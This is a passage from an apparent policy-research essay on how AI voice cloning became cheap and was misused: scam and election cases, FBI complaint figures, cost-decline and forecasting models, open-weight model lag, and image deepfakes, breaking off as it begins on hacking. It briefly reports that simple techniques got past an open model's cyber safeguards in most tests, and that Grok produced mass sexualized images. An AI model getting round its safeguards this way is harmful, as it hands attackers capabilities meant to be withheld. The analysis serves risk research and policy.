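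The clearest political case came in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

This is much better evidence of cheap misuse than the energy-firm fraud, because the person who made the fake described how he did it. It is weaker evidence about short clips, because Biden had been speaking in public for half a century, and a system that needed ten hours of his voice would have worked almost as well if it was as easy to use.

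Another case from the same month, which Sharma and colleagues cite, had a far less famous target. A high school athletic director in Maryland used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal. Few people would have hours of recordings of a principal, so the fall in data requirements probably mattered here.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. The next month, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable obtained by the Washington Post. The FBI warned again in December because the impersonation was continuing.

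The Financial Times reported that cloned voices had targeted elections outside the United States, in India, Britain, Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The newspaper attributed this to cheap, powerful tools from start-ups such as ElevenLabs. Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, and its count includes video as well as audio. The count covers only what its analysts found, but 82 is still a modest number for a year with so many elections.

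### What the FBI has counted

Individual cases can show that misuse happens, but not how common it is. The nearest thing to an official count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It recorded 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), this was the first time the FBI had given a figure for losses to AI-related scams. Huffman (2026) was still using that figure on 1 December 2026, in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*.

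The FBI has no separate figure for voice cloning, so the table shows the types of crime most likely to involve a fake voice.

| Type of crime | How a fake voice could help | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Celebrity or executive endorsements | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | An order to make a payment | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
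| Confidence and romance fraud | A relative in distress | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | A fake applicant in an online interview | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | A message from an official | 260 | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI says these scammers use AI to hold thousands of chat conversations at once and to fake videos and voices, but it does not divide the losses between these methods. The losses in the other four rows add up to about $69 million. Even if every case in those rows involved a cloned voice, voice cloning there would account for a third of one per cent of all losses reported to the FBI.

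The true figure could be higher, because the FBI applies the label only when a complaint mentions AI. Someone who thought they were talking to their grandson, or to his lawyer, may never learn that software made the voice. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly don't realise how far AI was involved.

The label can also make the count too high. A complaint needs only to refer to AI, so the count could include someone who lost money in a fake AI company even if the scammer used no AI. The FBI's figures for individual types of crime add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of its totals, and the FBI does not explain the difference.

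The FBI data also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024. A jump from no recorded cases to 22,364 would reflect a change in how cases were recorded.

The FTC doesn't seem to publish a separate count of cloned voices. When AARP, the American organisation for older people, compared the FTC's and FBI's 2025 figures, it used the FBI's number for AI fraud. Reported losses are also a small part of the total. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scams at a record $15.9 billion, against estimates that reach more than $500 billion a year. If the true total were $500 billion, victims would be reporting about 3% of their losses.

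### The grandparent scam before and after cloning

In the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a panicked relative, usually a grandchild, who needs money at once. The scam depends on a voice, and it is the example people most often give of what cloning makes possible. It predates voice cloning, since the FBI warned about it in 2014.

The figures below for 2021 to 2023 come from the FBI's *IC3 Elder Fraud Report* for each year. The 2024 figures come from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, which calls these "emergency scams".

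| Year | Complaints | Losses | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 450 | $6.5 million | Victims over 60 |
| 2022 | Almost 400 | $3.8 million | Victims over 60 |
| 2023 | Over 200 | $2.3 million | Victims over 60 |
| 2024 | 357 | $2.7 million | Apparently all ages |
| 2025 | Not given | Over $5 million | Apparently all ages, in the chapter on AI |

The lowest year in the series was 2023, even though ElevenLabs opened its service that January. This suggests that cheap cloning did not quickly set off a wave of these calls. Losses to the calls among people over 60 had fallen by almost two thirds since 2021. Older people had not simply stopped complaining to the FBI, because their reported losses to investment fraud rose fivefold over the same period.

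The increase in 2025 could be the first sign of an effect. Losses nearly doubled from 2024, and the FBI now describes cloning as a method used in this scam. But the bureau doesn't make clear whether every case in that figure involved AI, and the total is below what people over 60 alone lost in 2021, before convincing clones were on sale.

A few hundred complaints a year are also a very small fraction of the real number of cases. CBS News reported that 16 people were indicted in New Jersey over call centres in the Dominican Republic whose staff allegedly cheated hundreds of Americans by posing as their grandchildren. That one operation may have had more victims than the FBI had complaints from people over 60 in all of 2023. If victims became less willing to report, or told the FTC or local police instead, the FBI's numbers could fall while the crime grew. The series therefore can't rule out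 a rise in cloned calls, but it does make it hard to claim that official records show one before 2025.

### Defences that arrived after the tools

Ovadya and Whittlestone hoped that slowing a technology's release would give society time to build what they called a "sociotechnical immune system". Most of the defences against voice cloning came after the cloning tools.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, ten months after the ElevenLabs beta. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden call, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's prior consent.

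The ruling made it easier for regulators and state prosecutors to act against mass calls. It probably does little to stop someone willing to commit fraud, especially from abroad. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, but it used much older rules against faking a caller's number. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

Rules for political advertising moved more slowly. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring television and radio advertisers to disclose any use of AI. In *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that such rules were unlikely to take effect before early voting began and that the agency has no authority over online advertising. Sharma and colleagues still list the federal NO FAKES Act, which would ban unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice, as a bill.

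Banks had several years' warning that a voice was poor proof of identity. Sharma and colleagues mention experiments in which synthetic speech passed the voice checks of WeChat and Amazon's Alexa. In February 2023, a month after ElevenLabs opened its beta, a reporter for Vice used the service to pass Lloyds Bank's telephone check on his own account. OpenAI was still urging banks to phase out such checks in March 2024. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers. Banks therefore moved away from voice authentication slowly and incompletely, even though they had the money and a strong reason to act.

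### How long misuse took, and why

The delay depends heavily on which start and end points are used. Google's researchers cloned voices from five seconds of audio in June 2018, 67 months before the Biden robocall. Measured from January 2023, when clones became convincing and the public could buy them, the delay was 12 months. But the robocall was a single incident, so it does not by itself establish mass misuse, which means thousands of cases.

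AI-related fraud as a whole reached that level in official records in 2025, about seven years after the five-second system and two to three years after convincing clones went on sale. This is the latest possible date, because the FBI might well have found thousands of cases in 2024 if it had used the label then. There is no official date for voice cloning alone, since nobody has published a separate count. Two to three years is a reasonable guess at the delay after convincing public tools, but this assumes that cloned voices appear in a good share of the AI complaints.

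The conditions for misuse that Ovadya and Whittlestone listed help to explain the wait.

| Condition | In 2019 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do criminals know about it? | First press reports | Widely known, with FBI warnings |
| Can they find someone with the skills? | Programmer needed | No special skill needed |
| Can they reproduce it? | With public code, at modest quality | With finished tools |
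| Can they get around safeguards? | None on public code | Often by ticking a box |
| Does it fit existing crimes? | Yes, phone scams | Yes |
| Does the telephone network help? | Yes, numbers were easy to fake | The robocall in 2024 still used a false number |
| Does it pay? | Unclear | Apparently for investment fraud, unclear for family scams |

Criminals had suitable scams and could fake phone numbers from the start, so neither was holding them back. Voice-cloning tools became both more convincing and easier to use at about the same time, in January 2023, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered more. Before then, the easy tools offered only a fixed set of characters, while tools that could copy a real person were hard to use and not very convincing. The timing is consistent with criminals needing both improvements.

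Awareness probably mattered less, though it is hard to measure. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a trade-off in which publicity about voice scams can give criminals the idea but can also push telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number. Defences can't explain the long wait before 2023, because there were hardly any against cloned voices in that period.

Quality and ease of use don't explain why family scams stayed so rare in the records after 2023. Part of the reason is surely that victims don't recognise or report them, and another may be that the old method works well enough. A caller who sobs "Grandma, it's me" over a bad line can use the same script on every number in a list, and the victim often supplies the name. A scammer who clones a voice has to find a recording of a particular grandchild and their grandmother's phone number.

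Suppose an ordinary call succeeds with probability p₀ and a cloned one with probability p₁, that a success brings in L dollars, and that the extra research costs c dollars per call. Cloning is worth the trouble when

(p₁ − p₀) × L > c

The average loss per complaint in 2024 was about $7,600. If the research for each call took $20 of someone's time, which is only an assumption, cloning would pay if it won one extra victim in every 380 calls. That seems achievable, but a gang would also consider whether spending the $20 on extra calls without cloning would earn more. Nobody seems to have measured p₁ or p₀. The research cost c is likely to fall as AI gets better at searching social media, so family scams could increase even if cloning doesn't improve.

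In investment fraud, by contrast, a scammer can clone one celebrity's voice and use it in an advertisement shown to millions of people, with almost no research on each victim. This may be partly why investment fraud dominates the FBI's AI figures, although chatbots probably contributed a great deal too. Celebrities' voices are also available in hours of clear recordings, so scammers in the category with the largest recorded losses gained a lot from cheap, easy software but little from the fall in required audio from 25 hours to 15 seconds.

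## Economic and statistical models of falling capability costs

Voice cloning is a single case, so a forecast about AI help with hacking or virus design needs some further reason to expect those capabilities to get cheaper too. The best-developed reason comes from research on the cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance.

### How training gets cheaper

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could correctly label 93 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown open *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* with this example and trace the savings to two sources. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same accuracy. In their notation, a developer who spends i dollars on training gets performance

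p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into calculations and f_a turns calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

Two trends explain the falling cost in this example quite well. According to the cited research, the number of calculations machine-learning chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, and the number needed for 93 per cent accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which would reduce a cost of $1,000 in 2017 to about $6 in 2021.

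Greater efficiency, like falling data needs, has an access effect, which lets smaller budgets reach a given level of performance. It also has a *performance effect*, because the same budget buys a better model, so the largest spenders move ahead while others reach the level those spenders used to be at. Language models show both effects. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4.

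The access effect implies a rough timetable. If a capability first costs C₀ dollars to train and the cost halves every h months, an actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it after

h × log₂(C₀/B) months

If a new capability first appeared in a $100 million model and its training cost fell as fast as the image classifier's, an organisation with $1 million could train its own version after about three and a half years, and a person with $10,000 could after about seven. Nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities follow the classifier's rate, so these figures only illustrate how falling costs widen access.

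Leading developers keep their advantage only while performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Since then, extra computing has barely improved the leaders' results, and everyone else has caught up. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this kind of limit a performance ceiling. Voice cloning is probably close to its ceiling for short, neutral English sentences, because the best clones already do about as well as real recordings in listening tests. Hacking has no obvious ceiling, because attackers compete with defenders who are also improving.

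Not every dangerous capability starts out expensive, either. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute the more general belief that security risks grow in proportion to the computing used to train the largest language models. If a specialised model can do the damage, its cost may be low from the start, and the timetable above would greatly overestimate the warning time.

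### Who wants a capability once it is cheap

Toner uses the same pattern to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which only a few organisations can afford to build. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, however many better models exist. Controls on advanced chips may work for frontier targets, since the largest models need enormous computing clusters, but they get weaker every year for fixed-capability targets. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

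Her adaptation buffer can begin before a capability is first demonstrated, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's wide availability or by forecasting it earlier, for example by testing how much current models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the point of clear warning had already passed for models helping novices to create known pathogens.

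Falling costs also change who wants the capability. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework from the American research institute RAND, assumes that actors compare a capability's value to them with the cost of acquiring it. Those who value it most try to get it first. As the cost falls, actors with weaker motives also find it worthwhile, which widens the gap between the number who want the capability and the number governments are willing to allow. Governments have to keep the capability from everyone in that gap, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

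In a simplified model, each halving of a capability's cost doubles the number of actors who want it, and monitoring each actor costs the same. Enforcement costs therefore double with every halving. If the cost halves every six and a half months, as it did for the image classifier, a government that doubled its enforcement budget would gain only six and a half months. Export controls that doubled the cost of acquiring the capability would gain the same amount of time.

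In Sytsma's framework, failure is avoidable because it requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. Governments can delay failure by raising the cost of acquisition, and delay it further with enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. In the long run, Sytsma expects control of the models to matter less than control of the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, since those may stay scarce after the models have spread.

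### Why the voice-cloning figures don't fit these models

The recorded speech required fell from 24.6 hours for Tacotron 2 to 15 seconds for Voice Engine, an average of one halving every six months. The image classifier's cost fell at almost the same rate, but cost and the amount of speech required are different measures, so the similar rates don't establish a general law.

The quality of a cloned voice depends on at least three inputs:

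p = F(i, P, d)

Here i is spending on training compute, P is the amount of pretraining speech from other people, and d is the amount of audio from the target. Pilz, Heim and Brown assume a developer has enough data and ask how far i falls when performance, p, stays the same. The voice-cloning figures show how far d fell. Over the same years, P rose from zero for Tacotron 2, which learned only from its target, to millions of hours for the largest recent systems. Spending on training compute probably rose too.

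Economists would say that developers substituted one input for another. A car factory that buys robots needs fewer workers per car, but the smaller workforce doesn't show how much cheaper each car is to make. Similarly, d can fall several thousandfold with no improvement in chips or training algorithms if developers collect more of P. Voice-cloning methods also improved, but d alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from substitution. Putting the 5,900-fold ratio into a model of training costs would therefore give a meaningless answer.

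The cost of training a system as good as VALL-E 2, measured again each year, would fit these models. None of the published figures for target audio measures a cost like this. The price of generating a cloned voice doesn't fit either, because it is a marginal cost.

The trend in how much target audio voice cloning requires fits better in the earlier model by Tucker and colleagues, which dealt with data before Pilz, Heim and Brown adapted it to computing. If a would-be attacker is held back by a lack of recordings, documents or examples, voice cloning is a reasonable precedent for that shortage easing.

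Voice cloning is also a reason for caution about Sytsma's advice. Recordings of the target are one input needed to impersonate them with a general speech model, so in 2017 someone might have relied on the scarcity of recordings to protect private people. That protection mostly disappeared as general models improved. The models could make up for missing recordings because a recording is only information, and other people's voices contain much of the same information. An input that isn't information would be much harder to replace.

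### How far free models are behind

Few people need to train a model themselves, because they can download an open-weight one. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is easier to measure than the cost of training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight language model with the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

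Four other measurements produced somewhat different results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on its own general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry that Epoch AI published in October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

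| Source | What the models did | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General tasks, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General tasks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

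The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' capabilities, perhaps because developers can train on the same or similar questions. The lag also depends on the type of task. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking exercises. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations of this kind, and warns against applying its cyber figures to other capabilities.

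The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open model. Other major releases were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out. Counting from public releases can also make lags look shorter than they are, because a laboratory may have had an equally good private model before releasing one.

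Falling costs can explain only a small part of such short lags. At the image classifier's rate, training gets about 28 per cent cheaper in three months, far too little to bring a leading model within reach of a small organisation. The developers of the best open models must therefore be spending heavily or saving money in other ways, such as training on the outputs of closed models. People without much money get these models so soon because well-funded companies choose to give them away. Pilz, Heim and Brown treat the release of weights as a separate route for this reason, and a company can start or stop releasing weights at any time, regardless of what training costs.

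People who can download a model may not be able to run it. A free voice-cloning model can run on a phone, but the largest open language models need expensive hardware. Running them through a hosted service can still be cheap. AISI compared the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the hacking exercises that both solved every time. At advertised prices, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50. These marginal costs can fall quickly even if training a comparable model remains very expensive.

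### What a few data points can predict

Forecasts are uncertain even when the data series measures the right quantity. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, quantified this uncertainty using historical data on 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it falls by an average amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock that later years don't undo. They tested the method by forecasting from past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

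In its simplest form, with costs counted in halvings, let K be the typical size of one year's shock. A forecaster who has T years of data and looks τ years ahead can expect an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/T)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Beyond that point the second term dominates, so someone with six years of data has little basis for a forecast 20 years ahead.

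The best estimate of the drift is the total fall divided by the total time, so it depends only on the first and last points. The points in between are used to estimate K, the usual size of the shocks, which can't be determined from very few points.

The short-clip series shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster in January 2023 knew how much audio four systems needed to copy a chosen voice: 20 minutes for VoCo, one minute for Lyrebird, five seconds for Google's system and three seconds for VALL-E. The forecaster would have calculated that the requirement had halved 8.6 times in a little over six years, or 1.4 times a year on average.

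| Period | Length | Halvings that happened | Halvings at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoCo to Lyrebird | 5 months | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Lyrebird to Google's system | 14 months | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Google's system to VALL-E | 55 months | 0.7 | 6.4 |

None of the three periods was close to the average. If variance grows in proportion to the length of the gap, these differences from the average give a K of about 4.7 halvings, more than three times the average annual fall. The central forecast for January 2026 is then 0.16 seconds of audio. The 50 per cent range runs from 0.6 milliseconds to 44 seconds, and the 95 per cent range from a tiny fraction of a microsecond to more than 30,000 years.

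Qwen3-TTS, released that month, needed three seconds. This is inside the even-odds range, but the range is so wide that the result is weak evidence for the forecast. The absurd upper figure also shows that a random walk describes this series poorly. The series mixes claims with tests and levels off at a few seconds, whereas a random walk has no floor, so a more careful estimate of K would not fix the forecast.

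A longer, steadier record allows a much more precise forecast. With ten yearly changes that typically differ from the trend by half a halving, the same method gives a 95 per cent range for three years ahead that runs from about a fifth of the central forecast to about five times it. A range that narrow could reasonably be used for planning. Records of computing costs are closer to this length and steadiness than the voice-cloning figures are.

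Farmer and Lafond found that costs fall at different rates for different technologies, so anyone using one technology to forecast another also needs to know how widely those rates vary. That variation can't be estimated from a single technology, however many data points it has, so the whole voice-cloning record counts as one observation for a claim about dangerous capabilities in general.

Forecasts of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones have the same weakness. In June 2026, in *Prediction*, Dborin fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap between open and closed language models on one index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin also averaged the gap over 18 benchmarks, which gave a flat line at just under five months. The same history could therefore support a forecast that the gap would vanish within six months or a forecast that it would not change. On 3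 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days, using a different index.

### Whether to stop the spread or prepare for it

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors indefinitely. By her account, their plan is to track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft and build safeguards into the models. She accepts much of their reasoning, including the premise that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. If that is right, stopping most attacks isn't enough, which is a serious argument for keeping the tools from spreading at all.

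She objects that such a policy would have to become steadily more invasive as costs fell, and would still fail. She would rather use the buffer to prepare defences such as better security for power grids, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) similarly looks for ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harm from capabilities that have already spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also favours resilience, partly because restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure.

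Supporters of restrictions can reply that even a temporary delay is worthwhile. *How powerful AI gets cheap* predicts that once somebody demonstrates a strategically important capability, security officials will find it hard to justify leaving access unrestricted, though it leaves open whether governments will notice in time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic and thinks open-weight models have already made it pointless to debate restricting models that are good at hacking.

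The value of a delay depends on whom it delays. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. A state agency may be able to steal a withheld model or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital's security team can do neither. If the agency finds a substitute sooner on average than the hospital does, withholding gives the agency an advantage. But opportunistic attackers usually have no substitute, so a public release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should always release their models.

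A compromise is to give defenders early access and publish the model later. This helps only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose attackers need 1/λ years on average to find a substitute, defenders need 1/μ years to install protections, and the public release comes after τ years. If both times are random with constant rates, as Commey assumes, the chance that defenders finish first is

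μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for attackers is about 1.05 years. With that baseline and five months of early access, defenders who need a year on average finish first only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those who need three months. Even unlimited early access would raise the slower defenders' chance only to 51 per cent, because attackers keep looking for substitutes. The baseline is an assumption for illustration, but the calculation suggests that slow defenders may gain more from working faster than from longer early access.

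Five months is a realistic figure for the lag. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but their account fits the independent measurements of the lag. The lag gave defenders time to find vulnerabilities, though finding them only helps once they are fixed.

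Defences against voice cloning took a year or more. Toner concedes that the buffer for a capability could be too short, or the defences too hard to build, to prevent enormous damage. She also supports delaying the release of open equivalents by months or years. Her position is therefore close to that of the nonproliferation advocates who privately want a delay of only a year or two, and she disagrees mainly with those who think nonproliferation can last indefinitely.

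## Whether other dangerous capabilities follow the same path

A policy of delaying and preparing depends on how long the delay is likely to last. Voice cloning can help estimate that only for capabilities that resemble it, and checking the resemblance requires working out why cloning came to need so little data.

### What made voice cloning cheap

Six things about voices seem to have mattered most.

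1. A general model can infer the missing input. A three-second clip lacks many of the sounds of English, and the model estimates them from people with similar voices.
2. Training data is abundant. Developers found millions of hours of other people's speech.
3. Anyone can judge the output at once. A user can hear that a clone is bad and try again.
4. No physical step follows. The finished product is a sound file.
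5. One good-enough output does the harm. A single fake recording of President Biden went out to thousands of voters.
6. Somebody publishes the general model, or sells access to it with weak checks.

These conditions come from one case, so some may be unnecessary and others may be missing. A capability that meets them may still cause little harm. Family scams, for example, stayed rare in the FBI's records even after voice cloning became cheap.

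Being able to judge results quickly helps developers as well as users. In the last stage of training ZONOS3-Mini, Clark and colleagues had the model say each sentence eight times. Software, rather than human listeners, scored every attempt for correct words and voice likeness, and training then pushed the model towards the better attempts. This method improves a model much more slowly if each result takes weeks to appear.

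### Voices in languages with little speech to learn from

Cloning in other languages is a good test of how much training data matters, because the method stays the same across languages. Clark and colleagues tested their own model and several rivals in 35 languages, using speech-recognition software to count the words each clone got wrong.

| Language | Real recordings | Qwen3-TTS | CosyVoice 3 | ZONOS3-Mini |
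|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.9% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Turkish | 9.6% | 37.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% |
| Polish | 4.5% | 51.2% | 88.8% | 3.7% |

Qwen3-TTS and CosyVoice 3, another open system, officially support fewer languages than the test covered. Both do well in Spanish and fail in Polish. The low error rate of ZONOS3-Mini suggests that Polish isn't especially hard once a model has learned it. (For some languages the recognition software is itself unreliable. It got 29 per cent of the words wrong in real Hebrew recordings.)

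CosyVoice 3 could copy a Polish speaker's voice from a few seconds of audio, even though it couldn't speak Polish. Its Polish clones scored 81 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, close to ZONOS3-Mini's 83.

*BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes adding Bangla to Chatterbox, a free model pretrained on English. More than 230 million people speak Bangla, but the researchers knew of no open zero-shot system for the form spoken in Bangladesh. They prepared 520 hours of Bangla speech from 36 people. Thirteen professional actors recorded 367 of those hours in a Dhaka studio, and the rest came from public datasets. Each actor recorded about 28 hours, slightly more than Google had of the one speaker for Tacotron 2.

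The computing was cheap by comparison, taking about 100 hours on one data-centre processor, or $300 assuming a price of $3 an hour. Afterwards the model could clone a new speaker's voice from three to ten seconds of Bangla. Twenty-four native listeners rated similarity at 4.47 out of 5 for clones made from five seconds, 4.51 for clones made from ten, and 4.79 for real recordings.

A 100-hour subset still gave a usable result, though naturalness fell from 4.56 to 4.18 and the share of characters that software transcribed incorrectly rose from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues had picked those 100 hours to cover rare combinations of sounds. When they picked 100 hours at random instead, the error rate was 7.1 per cent, so careful selection can apparently replace a good deal of volume. An earlier Bangla system used 3,850 hours, but its developers never released it, so a direct comparison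 isn't possible.

Convincing English voice clones appeared around 2023, so people in Bangladesh had roughly three more years before a free model could imitate them well in Bangla. A forecast based on how much audio a model needs from the person being cloned would have missed this delay, which came from a shortage of recordings of other Bangla speakers to train on.

### Fake pictures of a real person

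Generating images of a real person is the closest match to voice cloning. Image models learn what people look like from huge collections of pictures, mostly from the internet, so a user has to supply only what makes one person recognisable. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines the models that people adapt for this purpose and share online. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

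Most of the makers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Suppose part of a model is a table W with m rows and n columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all m × n numbers in it. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables,

W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. Training then adjusts only r × (m + n) numbers. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 and an r of 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

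Many model makers said they used as few as 20 photos of the person. One online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which an enthusiast can buy. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photos, so 20 may not be enough for the best results. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons, so they could not test how quality changes with the number of photos.

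The number of photos needed doesn't explain when misuse grew. In 2020 Tucker and colleagues already knew of a deepfake system that could work from 32 video frames. That system did a different job, but 20 photos is only a little less than 32 frames. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs published the weights of Flux, a better image model that was also easy to adapt. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 a month. In voice cloning, too, the required input had stopped falling years before the public got good tools.

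Sharing made likeness images even easier to produce, because people who downloaded a celebrity model needed no photos and no training run. The average celebrity model had about 430 downloads. Only 2,804 people had uploaded such models, including one who had uploaded 975, and they supplied a much larger number of users.

Of the 2,083 likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96 per cent depicted women, and the descriptions of many models suggested sexual use. At least one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Fake sexual pictures can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake, so they don't have to be as convincing as a voice on a scam call. It is therefore hard to accept Qi Haotian's remark in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese researchers, that deepfakes do limited harm in isolation. The remark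 is more plausible for political influence, which Qi was writing about.

Misuse can spread even faster when a company builds the capability into a popular service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including 23,000 showing children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Users could ask Grok to edit a photo without downloading or training a model. On 9 January xAI limited editing to paying users, and five days later the social network X stopped Grok from digitally undressing real people.

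The campaigners based the estimate on a sample they sorted with an AI tool. They did not look at users' requests, so the estimate mixes altered photos of real people with images of people who don't exist. Even so, it suggests that a capability can spread without anyone publishing a model's weights. A hosted service can reach more people sooner, although its owner can switch the feature off.

### Breaking into computers

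Hacking shares most of the features that made voice cloning cheap. Unskilled attackers don't know about software flaws or how to exploit them, but a general model can learn much of this from the enormous amount of public code. Many attempts succeed or fail within seconds, and hacking requires no laboratory work.

The main difference is length. A voice clone is one product, while a break-in at a large company is a chain of steps. If an attack has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

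pⁿ

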